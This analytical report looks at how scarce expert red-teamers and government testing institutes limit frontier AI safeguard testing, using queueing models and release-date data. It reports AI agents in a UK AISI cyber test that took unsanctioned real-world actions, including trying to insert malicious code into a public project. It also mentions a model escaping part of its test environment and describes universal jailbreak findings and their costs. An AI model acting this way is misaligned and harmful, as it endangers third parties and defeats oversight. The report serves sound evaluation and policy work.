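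Testers may find the first serious failure in a safeguard very early. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's red team had broken the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This was probably the test of GPT-5.5 described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, in which UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Showing that a repaired safeguard holds takes far longer, because testers have to keep trying to break it, without success, for long enough to be convincing.

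OpenAI reported that it and outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns stress-testing its 2025 biology safeguards, not counting government testing. Jailbreak specialists probably did much of this work. If all of it had required biologists with adversarial experience, it would have used nearly seven weeks of the estimated time such biologists have available for all developers and governments combined.

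### Two institutes of very different sizes

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. An Associated Press story published by ABC News that November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of the UK budget. The ratios differ because the reports counted CAISI's funding differently, so they don't show that the gap widened. Transformer's $15 million included half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, while the Associated Press counted only the regular $10 million. Both reports imply a UK budget of $80 to $90 million a year (eight times $10 million or six times $15 million).

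The New York Times puts government funding for UK AISI at £360 million, or about $480 million. This is presumably a multi-year total, since it would last five or six years at $80 to $90 million a year.

Staff numbers are a better guide than funding to how many tests each institute can run, since UK AISI also spends money on research grants. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, which gives CAISSI about 30 by Transformer's ratio. The Associated Press reported departures from CAISSI but not how many, and replacements will be slow to arrive. On September 30, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the center's teams, including Chem/Bio and Cyber, as not hiring. This doesn't show whether the center is held back by money or a lack of suitable people.

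If CAISI divides 30 people evenly among its six teams, each team has five. The biology and cyber teams mainly measure what models can do, while the Agent Security team handles jailbreaks and red-teaming. A developer that wants CAISI to attack its biology safeguards would therefore probably need people from two small teams. CAISI can borrow some expertise, since specialists from other agencies take part in its evaluations. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but the same five people can't work full-time on two tests at once.

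UK AISI has recruited staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It pays employees below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, less than two-thirds of what Anthropic offered a biological safety scientist. Many employees gave up much higher pay to work there. A government institute can compensate with interesting work and access to several companies' models, but this probably works best for people who can afford to earn less.

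| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 in May 2026 | About 30 in July 2026, estimated from Transformer's ratio |
| Yearly budget | $80–90 million, estimated from the two ratios | $10 million, plus $5 million a year from a temporary loan |
| Biology | Red-teamers and biosecurity specialists working together | Chem/Bio team, not hiring in September |
| Cyber | Specialists who test models and build simulated networks | Cyber team, not hiring in September |
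| Highest ordinary pay | £145,000 (about $195,000) | No figure on the careers page |
| Testing record | 22 models in an older count | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

The last row is a poor basis for comparison, because one model can go through several evaluations. The UK figure comes from Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, which also mentions 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards. A hundred employees would have had to make 18,000 attempts each, so software or people outside the institute must have made most of them.

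CAISI's total of 40 evaluations gives a better sense of its pace. The two institutes published a joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. If CAISI completed most of them between then and May 2026, it averaged a little over two evaluations a month, though some were probably much smaller than the work on ChatGPT Agent.

Leadership has been unstable too. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April 2026 after four days, and his successor resigned within months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. According to the Associated Press, two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others hope the center will gain influence and money. A House bill would raise its budget to $20 million, still about a quarter of UK AISI's.

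### More work for the same testers

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, so five developers could now ask for its time. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day and had signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, according to its list of updates. An agreement doesn't guarantee a test, and these developers may have used the institutes before. But if all five have a model ready in the same month, CAISI's small teams will have to choose whom to test first or test everyone less thoroughly.

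Both institutes have other duties. The US government's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, including standards work and assessing foreign AI systems. In July 2026, the two institutes jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. UK AISI also studies political persuasion and AI systems that resist oversight, so not all of its 100 employees are available to work on misuse safeguards.

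In June, President Trump directed his team to write tests of the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration had settled the details by August 3. The official who confirmed this didn't explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Transformer had reported earlier that CAISI would play a crucial role in the planned voluntary standards. If its Cyber team also has to run these tests, it will have less time for safeguard work, though the additional work could be small if the tests run automatically on existing benchmarks.

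Private testers may also soon have more customers. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House announced the deadline on December 3, four weeks in advance. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

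It is unclear how many biology or cyber experts the auditors will need. The announced controls focus on whether models behave as intended and stay out of computer systems they shouldn't enter, so auditors will need specialists in AI and computer security far more than virologists. An audit can also begin with documents and interviews, so hiring an auditor by December 31 doesn't require six full technical tests that month.

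Independence may be the greater difficulty, because a firm that has spent months helping a developer improve its safeguards may be a poor choice to audit them. If a company hires its usual red-teamers as auditors, it may have to find new red-teamers. Six companies doing this at once would put more pressure on the few firms that can do either job.

### Which testers appear for which developers

System cards and testers' reports show that developers use the same testing organizations. Some cards don't name the testers. Anthropic reported external red-teaming of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and its card for Mythos 5.1 mentions an outside partner that saw the model break out of part of its test environment. The table draws on the cards and on other accounts that identify the testers. "Not stated" means the source in the last column gives no length.

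| Developer and model | Outside tester | What it tested | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | SecureBio | Virology knowledge | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | UK AISI and CAISSI | Classifiers | Not stated | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | Biology safeguards | May to August 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | CAISSI | Product security | July 2025 | OpenAI |
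| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Cyber abilities | Results six days after the announcement | The New York Times |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Biology abilities and refusals | April 2–9, 2026 | SecureBio |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Cyber safeguards | Probably six hours to break them | Digital Watch, The New York Times |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Several vulnerabilities found | Not stated | Transformer |
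| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | UK AISI | Several vulnerabilities found | Not stated | Transformer |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biology abilities and refusals | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Cyber abilities | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Abilities that could help it evade monitoring | "Limited amount of testing time" | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Unnamed partner | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |
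| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Biology abilities and refusals | October 26 to November 13, 2026 | SecureBio |

SecureBio and UK AISI have both worked on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI has also found safety gaps in Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times. Beyond testing individual models, Irregular and UK AISI have done joint research on how to measure models' cyber abilities. These overlaps are the most direct public evidence that developers depend on a shared pool of testers.

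Sharing a tester doesn't always cause a delay. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview in April 2026 and on GPT-5.5 around the end of that month, so it can test rival models within a few weeks of each other. But it had less time than it wanted for GPT-6 Astra and couldn't finish the part of its monitoring tests in which the model acts as an agent. It may have been short of time because of its other work or because it received the model late.

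CAISSI appears in the table only for 2025, but it may have kept testing since then. Transformer reported that CAISSI seemed to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable shortly before the US government restricted them. It also reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments. Outsiders have since had to rely on developers' system cards, and Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISSI in the cards for GPT-5.6 or for Mythos and Fable.

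### How one incident removed testing capacity

On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. AI agents had acted against real people and organizations on the internet while trying to solve a simulated hacking challenge, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

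The institute stopped the related tests within an hour and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It then had to review all 122 runs, using software and expert readers, and began checking older tests for similar behavior. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. On October 1, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the first phase of this work was complete and that most evaluation activity could resume that week.

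The incident took up staff time as well as pausing tests, because several UK AISI teams worked on the repairs, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. If 20 of the institute's 100 employees spent nine weeks on the problem, that was 180 person-weeks, as much as a staff of 30 at CAISI could work in six weeks. The 20 is an assumption, but an institute this small can't move several teams to an emergency without slowing other work.

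OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. UK AISI had little time to test the model, though OpenAI doesn't blame the pause for this, and still contributed four tests that didn't require the model to act as an agent. Irregular tested the model's cyber abilities, so OpenAI still had an outside opinion. A developer that relied on UK AISI alone for high-risk cyber tests might have had to wait or release its model with less evidence.

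Developers can also prevent outside testing by withholding a model, even when testers have time. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident while it tightened their security. It had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations, but UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction, so nationality doesn't fully explain the decision. Anthropic lost the chance to fix before launch any problems UK AISI might have found.

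A second tester is a useful backup if it doesn't need the same permission or equipment as the first. A private firm that runs its tests on UK AISI's systems would have to stop if those systems became unavailable. A firm with its own secure network might continue, although a developer worried about runaway agents could suspend both testers at once. Question-and-answer biology tests are less likely to be suspended for this reason because the model doesn't need to act on the internet.

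UK AISI has since returned to demanding cyber work. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on December 2 that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult simulated network. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had failed to complete one of the institute's earlier simulations, an industrial control system that no model had yet beaten. UK AISI's cyber specialists will now have to build harder networks with tighter security while developers are asking them to test safeguards.

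## Calculating the delay when experts are shared

When several developers need the same expert testers in the same months, the delay depends on how many expert-hours the developers need, how many the testers can supply and whose project goes first. A planner can calculate the minimum delay from a few numbers, then work out how much a rival's project adds.

### The shortest possible preparation time

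Some steps, such as red-teaming a classifier and fixing its weaknesses, have to follow one another. The longest chain of such steps takes a certain number of weeks even with unlimited experts. With a limited number of experts, there is also a minimum set by the hours they can work. Preparation takes at least as long as the larger of the two:

$$T \ge \max\left(L,\ \frac{H_1}{C_1},\ \frac{H_2}{C_2},\ \dots\right)$$

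Here $L$ is the length of the longest chain in weeks, $H_i$ is the number of hours the project needs from experts with skill $i$, and $C_i$ is the number of hours a week those experts can give it.

Each skill needs its own fraction. If the available cyber experts need four weeks to do their work and the available biologists need ten, the developer waits at least ten weeks, and hiring more cyber experts won't shorten the wait.

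When experts work in pairs, the scarcer skill limits the pace. Suppose virologists can offer 180 hours a week and jailbreak specialists 150. They can do only 150 paired hours a week, so a job that needs 1,800 paired hours takes 12 weeks, instead of the ten it would take if jailbreak specialists could match the virologists' hours. Each week, 30 virologist-hours go unused, and recruiting more virologists would only increase that number. The developer could instead look for another 30 hours a week from jailbreak specialists, or reduce the pairing. If only 600 of the virologists' 1,800 hours need a partner, the jailbreak specialists finish their share in four weeks and the whole job takes ten.

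### One developer, then three

In this illustrative example, a developer plans three rounds of biology red-teaming that need 600 expert-hours each, or 1,800 in total. Twelve experts each give 15 hours a week, or 180 hours together, so the developer waits ten weeks for the work to be finished. For comparison, OpenAI's three campaigns in 2025 averaged more than 1,600 hours each, though jailbreak specialists probably did much of that work.

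Suppose two rival developers also need identical jobs done. The total rises to 5,400 hours, which takes the same 12 experts 30 weeks. If the experts divide each week equally among the developers, each developer gets 60 hours a week and all three wait 30 weeks. If the experts finish one job before starting the next, the developers wait 10, 20 and 30 weeks, so two finish sooner than under equal sharing and the third finishes at the same time.

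Equal sharing is still likely when nobody coordinates. Each expert takes on several clients and splits the week between them, and no company has to agree to go last.

The example so far leaves out the time engineers need to fix what the red-teamers found after each of the first two rounds. OpenAI took a week to send SecureBio corrected versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, so suppose each fix takes a week. A developer working alone now needs 12 weeks, and the experts lose 360 hours waiting for the engineers.

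When other jobs are waiting, the experts don't have to lose those hours. They can start on the second developer's model while the first developer's engineers work on the fix, then go back when it is ready. They can also rotate, doing one full round for each developer in turn. A round takes the whole group three and a third weeks, so almost seven weeks pass before they return to the first developer, and its fix is finished long before then.

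| Schedule | First developer finishes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job at a time, no fixes | Week 10 | Week 20 | Week 30 |
| Equal shares, no fixes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One job at a time, experts idle during fixes | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Equal shares, with fixes | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| First developer has priority, others fill the gaps | 12 | 22 | 32 |
| Full rounds in rotation | 23.3 | 26.7 | 30 |

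Equal sharing does badly because all three developers finish each round at the same time. Their engineers then make fixes in the same week, and the experts have nothing to test. Under rotation, every developer finishes earlier than under equal sharing. The priority schedule has the shortest average wait, 22 weeks, but it requires the developers to agree on an order.

The table leaves out the time experts lose when they switch between clients. They have to remember each company's policies and keep its secrets from the others, so switching in the middle of a round would slow them down. This favors rotation, which has fewer switches.

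In the example, adding experts shortens the work only up to a point. Suppose each round needs at least a week, however many people join in, because red-teamers build on their earlier attempts. The work then takes at least five weeks, three for the rounds and two for the fixes. Forty experts at 15 hours a week could finish a 600-hour round in one week, so if only one developer needed them, a forty-first wouldn't speed up the work.

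### Training people during a project

An obvious response to a 30-week wait is to train more people, but at first this makes the experts slower. Suppose 12 trainees join the 12 experts and need 36 expert-hours of teaching a week for ten weeks. After that they work at the full rate. (The figures in this part leave out the time for fixes.)

During training, the experts have 144 hours a week for red-teaming instead of 180, so they complete 1,440 hours in ten weeks. A single 1,800-hour job then has 360 hours left. All 24 people can now supply 360 hours a week, so they finish in one more week, and the job takes 11 weeks instead of ten.

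With three jobs, 3,960 hours of work remain after week ten, and the larger group of experts needs 11 weeks to complete them. The last developer finishes in week 21 instead of week 30. If the experts take the jobs in turn, the first developer finishes one week later, the second four weeks earlier and the third nine weeks earlier. A developer whose job comes first therefore has little reason to lend its experts as teachers, even though the developers as a whole benefit.

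Training shortens the total time only if the experts already have enough work waiting for them. The break-even point, measured in weeks of work at the old pace, is

$$W^* = D\left(1 + \frac{\ell}{g - 1}\right)$$

where $D$ is the length of the training in weeks, $\ell$ is the share of the experts' time that teaching takes, and $g$ is the group's capacity afterward as a multiple of what it was before. In the example, $D$ is 10, $\ell$ is 0.2 and $g$ is 2, so training pays off once more than 12 weeks of work are waiting. If half the trainees leave at the end, $g$ falls to 1.5 and the break-even point rises to 14 weeks. The three jobs would then take about 25 weeks, which is still better than 30.

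Whether training more experts shortens the delay depends most on how long the training takes. If it takes 52 weeks, about the minimum for exploit writers, and the teaching load is the same, training shortens the delay only when the existing experts have a backlog of more than 62 weeks.

### Why waits grow near full use

In the example, all three jobs arrive together. More often a planner has no idea when a rival will show up and knows only roughly how busy the experts are. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an average for that case. In the simplest queue, jobs arrive at random and one team does them one at a time. Their lengths vary a lot, with many short jobs and a few very long ones. If the team is busy for a share $u$ of the time, the average wait before it starts a new job is

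$$W = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \text{average job length}$$

The formula comes from counting the jobs ahead of a new one. In this model, the chance that exactly $n$ jobs are ahead is $(1-u)u^n$, so the average number is $u/(1-u)$. Multiplying that by the average job length gives the average delay. The job already in progress counts in full because, with this distribution of job lengths, the time a job has already run doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to take.

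When the team is busy 50 percent of the time, the average wait equals one job length. At 80 percent it is four job lengths, at 90 percent nine and at 95 percent 19. If jobs take ten weeks, adding one job for every eight moves the team from 80 to 90 percent and raises the average wait from 40 weeks to 90. The wait grows this fast because the team can catch up only in its spare time. If a job runs over by two weeks, a team with a fifth of its time free needs ten weeks to recover, and a team with a tenth free needs 20.

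The 90-week wait is too high to use in a project plan, however, because the simple queue can grow without limit. Only a few companies build the leading models, and each will usually wait for one job to finish before sending the next. If three developers do this and each job takes ten weeks, none waits more than 20 weeks for its job to start. A developer facing a long wait may also leave the queue and release the model to a few vetted users.

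The pattern of arrivals matters as much as the average load. Twelve experts would be busy 80 percent of the time in each of these cases, all with ten-week jobs on average:

| How jobs arrive | Average wait before a job starts |
|---|---|
| One every 12.5 weeks exactly | 0 weeks |
| Three together every 37.5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| At random, all the same length | 20 weeks |
| At random, with widely varying lengths | 40 weeks |

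A more general approximation accounts for most of this by multiplying the simple formula by $(c_a^2 + c_s^2)/2$. $c_a$ is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its average, and $c_s$ is the same ratio for job lengths. Both equal 1 in the simplest queue. If all jobs are instead the same length, $c_s$ is 0 and the wait halves. The approximation still assumes that each gap between arrivals is independent of the last, which fails if one company's launch makes its rivals hurry.

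### How often releases overlapped in 2026

Release dates give some idea of how often companies needed experts at the same time. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* (2026) and Google's Gemini release notes (2026). The November date for Gemini comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Google's notes. The date for Mythos Preview comes from Evertune (2026), a company that tracks AI products, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9. As a partial check, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give the same dates for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon as their makers do.

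| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 (5th) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5th) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19th) |
| March | – | GPT-5.4 (5th) | – |
| April | Mythos Preview (7th) | GPT-5.5 (23rd) | – |
| May | – | – | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19th) |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9th) | – | – |
| July | – | GPT-5.6 (9th) | – |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1st) | GPT-6 Astra (3rd) | – |
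| October | – | – | Gemini 4 Argon (13th) |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 Astra (17th) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10th) |

The table lists 15 launches of leading models, and choosing them takes some judgment. It includes GPT-5.3-Codex because strong coding models matter for cyber misuse, and leaves out cheaper models such as Claude Opus 5, which reused existing protections.

Suppose experts are busiest in the 33 days before each launch, the upper limit for GPT-6 Astra. All 15 of these periods overlapped with at least one rival's, and ten overlapped with both rivals' at some point. From January 3 to November 16, at least two companies were in such a period on 151 of 318 days. All three were in one on 44 days, including every day from October 15 to November 8.

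Launches this frequent would overlap a lot even if the companies had not clustered them. Anthropic was within 33 days of a launch for 52 percent of the time, OpenAI for 61 percent and Google for 40 percent. If the companies had chosen their dates independently, these periods would have overlapped for at least two companies on about 163 days, and for all three on about 40. The actual figures are very close to these. Three pairs of rival launches came within two days of each other, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but 15 launches are too few to show whether that was deliberate.

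Launches of leading models were bunched in 2026. No company launched one in August, and then all three did within nine days in November. The dates don't show that the companies timed their launches to match, but bunching causes the same trouble for testers whatever the reason.

The dates may also understate the competition for experts, because they already include any delays. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing. If a shortage of testers pushes two launches apart, the actual dates show less overlap than the companies had planned.

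Counting from limited releases also raises the number of periods that overlap with both rivals' periods from ten to 13 of the 15. According to Evertune, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to selected partners on June 26, and Google gave vetted cyber defenders a new model two weeks before its general release as Gemini 4 Argon on September 30.

Cyber experts have more launches to prepare for than the table shows. The site endoflife.date also lists GPT-5.6 Cyber on August 7 and GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, and Google Cloud lists Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on September 16. GPT-5.6 Cyber came soon after a three-week gap in July when no leading model was within 33 days of launch. Google offers its cyber version only to approved customers, which probably reduces the safeguard work, but someone still has to decide what those customers may do with it.

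The launches also allow a rough estimate of how busy biologists might be. If each of the 15 had needed 1,800 expert-hours, the total would be 27,000 hours in 46 weeks, or 587 a week. That is 78 percent of the 750 weekly hours that the estimated 150 biologists could supply, and the simple formula gives a wait of 3.6 job lengths. If reused safeguards halved the hours, demand would fall to 39 percent of capacity and the wait would fall by more than four-fifths, to 0.6 job lengths. It is therefore important to know what share of launches need new expert work.

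Long waits also make the results less useful. Anthropic's five launches in the table came about ten weeks apart on average, so a 30-week test would end after two newer models had appeared and about when a third was due. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a similar lag. It summarizes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, one of whom pointed out that research shaping policy that year was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. The report calls this lack of timely evidence the "binding constraint" on reducing risk, and attributes it to the pace and structure of testing and the difficulty of measuring biology. It does not count expert-hours, so it supports the view that testing is slow but does not show that a shortage of experts is the reason.

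### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one number at a time in the example, with fixes included. The last column assumes the experts rotate between three developers.

| Change | One developer alone | Last of three developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Experts give 5 hours a week instead of 15 | 32 | 90 |
| Experts work full-time, 40 hours a week | 5.8 | 11.3 |
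| Five rounds instead of three | 20.7 | 50 |
| Each round needs 300 hours instead of 600 | 7 | 15 |
| Each fix takes four weeks instead of one | 18 | 30 |

The hours each expert can give have the largest effect on the delay, and they are among the least certain inputs. A planner can improve on the guess of five hours a week for biologists by asking the people on the list how many hours they would commit to in writing. That will probably improve the forecast more than carefully counting test questions.

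The number of rounds is harder to predict because it depends on what the red-teamers find. Two rounds might be enough if they find only small gaps in the first, but a flaw that forces a redesign could lead to five. Automated grading would mainly reduce the hours per round in this table.

Faster engineering helps a developer working alone, but not the last of three developers sharing experts, because even a four-week fix is finished while the experts are busy with the other two models. A company could put more engineers on its fixes, see no improvement in its release date, and wrongly conclude that the engineers had been slow.

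### Working back to a start date

Suppose the developer in the example wants to release its model on August 31, 2027. The red-teamers need a working model 12 weeks earlier, by June 8. If one rival's job starts at the same time and has priority, the developer needs 22 weeks and the date moves to March 30. With two rivals ahead, it needs 32 weeks and the date is January 19.

The developer may not have a model to test by then. If the model won't be ready until June 8, the planner can count forward from that date. Release would fall on August 31 with no rival ahead in line, November 9 with one, or January 18, 2028 with two. The planner should take all three dates to whoever sets the release schedule. Launches overlapped often in 2026, so the August date is a poor default unless the developer has reserved the experts' hours in a contract. The planner can also move threat modeling and test writing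 to the months before June, so that they don't compete with red-teaming for the experts' time.

When the release date can't move, the planner can turn the calculation around and find how much expert time it requires:

$$C = \frac{H}{T - F}$$

where $H$ is the number of expert-hours, $T$ is the number of weeks available and $F$ is the time set aside for fixes. In 33 days, three rounds don't fit at all, because the longest chain alone takes 35. Two rounds with one fix between them need 1,200 hours in about 3.7 weeks, or 323 hours a week. That takes 22 experts at 15 hours a week or about eight full-time, and the developer needs their agreement before it knows exactly when the 33 days will begin.

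## Checking whether experts are the cause of a delay

All these calculations assume that a shortage of expert-hours is holding the project up. A safeguard can also be late or weak for other reasons. Outsiders see much the same result whatever the cause, either a delayed release or a successful jailbreak, but someone with access to the project's records can usually identify the cause.

| Cause | Sign | What would help |
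|---|---|---|
| Expert shortage | Work is ready and waits for an expert to start | More expert-hours |
| Engineering time | Experts have reported a weakness and nobody has fixed it yet | More engineers |
| Computing cost | A classifier works in tests but runs on only part of the traffic | More hardware or a cheaper classifier |
| Late model access | Experts are free and have nothing to test | An earlier working model |
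| Reluctance to block legitimate users | A stricter setting exists and the developer leaves it off | Accepting more false alarms, or a more precise classifier |
| Lack of money or authority | Suitable people apply, but there is no post or nobody may hire them | A budget or a signature |
| Low priority | Nobody is responsible for a known weakness | A manager's decision |

The simplest check is to record when each piece of work was ready for an expert, when the expert started and finished, and when engineers finished acting on the result. The wait for experts delayed the release only if the release would have come earlier without that wait. Suppose a batch of answers is ready on June 1, biologists start reading on June 15 and finish on June 22, and engineers complete the fix on July 6. If the biologists had started on June 1, the fix would have been ready two weeks earlier. But if a cyber fix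 for the same model also takes until July 6, the model could not have been released any earlier, so the wait for biologists did not delay it.

The dates can overstate or understate a shortage of experts. If the model arrives three weeks late and the biologists have moved on to another client, the record will show a wait for biologists, even though the late model caused it. A shortage can also cause no delay, because a developer that expects to find no virologists may drop the test and release on time. UK AISI did not finish all the work it had planned for its short test of GPT-6 Astra, yet there was no reported delay to the launch. A planner should therefore keep a list of the tests that staff wanted but cut.

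Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, discussed several of the other causes on *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks developers are adopting classifiers that read a model's internal activity mainly to save on computing costs, since these classifiers reuse calculations the model has already made. Reluctance to block users matters more in cyber than in biology. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, it treated the question as biology and passed him to a weaker model, which annoyed him but cost Anthropic little. An equally cautious safeguard in cyber would affect the programmers who bring in much of the revenue. Developers also differ in the priority they give to fixing safeguards. When FAR.AI reported what it considered serious universal jailbreaks, one developer said the problem was "not on our roadmap", while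 another treated the same kind of output as an emergency.

### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measured

FAR.AI's testing is the best public evidence for separating these causes, because it used the same attacks on four companies' models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

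The team tried the attacks on 72 harmful requests in each of five domains. Half were technical questions that were dangerous in themselves, and half were simpler questions with an obvious harmful purpose. To save money, the team ran an attack on all 72 requests only if it had worked on at least half of a sample of eight and then at least half of a sample of 24. If it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72, the team counted it as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

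The team found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 among the random attacks and 385 among the red-teamer's 500. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 18 and 231, respectively. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The table compares that cost with the share of technical requests that each company's filters blocked when nobody attempted a jailbreak.

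| Domain | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 38.9% | $307 | 2.8% |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | 80.6% | Over $14,200 | 97.2% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 2.8% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost of finding a jailbreak was over $14,200 in every domain, a statistical lower bound for cases where the team found none. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower costs for Grok, $58 overall and $24 in cyber, because it divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found.

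The test leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so finding nothing doesn't mean a model is secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave says his team generally needs weeks to find one in the best-defended models.

The biology results may slightly overstate how well Grok and Gemini resist jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used AI graders, which missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score 67 percent, below the 75 percent bar. But the graders also missed 27 percent of successful jailbreaks in explosives, where the team still found many universal jailbreaks, so the error probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The filters' much higher blocking rates in biology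 also suggest that the difference is real.

### Effort or access to experts

A lack of experts doesn't seem to determine how strong a safeguard is. By the estimates above, about 150 suitable biologists are available, compared with about 480 people who can judge a working exploit, yet biology is the only domain in which Grok and Gemini held up. Google was evidently able to build a filter that stopped nearly every plain biology request, but its filters stopped none of the plain cyber requests.

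The models could also identify harmful requests without an expert's help. When Timm and colleagues asked the four models to label all 360 requests, three labeled every one harmful or blocked it, and Grok missed one. The attacks worked by getting the models to comply with requests they could identify as harmful. Stopping such attacks mostly requires engineers and jailbreak specialists, and other developers already use the defenses that FAR.AI recommends.

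Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and credited investment in engineering. The security company F5 ranked Grok 4.5 last among the models added to its August index of general jailbreak resistance, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026). F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a later version of the index, ranks Grok 4.7 third. F5's test isn't about weapons, but such fast improvement is hard to explain if the obstacle was a shortage of experts, who take years to train.

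The argument that a shortage of experts causes delays is that biology may be well defended because experts have already done the work there. Developers started with biology, and Gleave estimates that a safeguard needs about a year of refinement with outside feedback. Biologists have also produced tools such as *BioTIER*. Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones is harder in chemistry, because treaties openly list the weapons, and manufacturing them, which is the sensitive part, resembles ordinary industry. FAR.AI paid two outside specialists to rate each technical request, and they agreed less often in chemistry and explosives than in other areas. Gleave thinks a small safeguards team might need chemists to sort out such cases, and might never get around to it.

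That would explain a weak chemistry filter better than a missing cyber filter at Google, which employs many security specialists. It also describes a team that hasn't looked for chemists rather than one that couldn't find any. FAR.AI needed only 360 expert ratings for its 180 technical requests. At 15 minutes each, that is 90 hours of expert time, which any of these companies could easily arrange.

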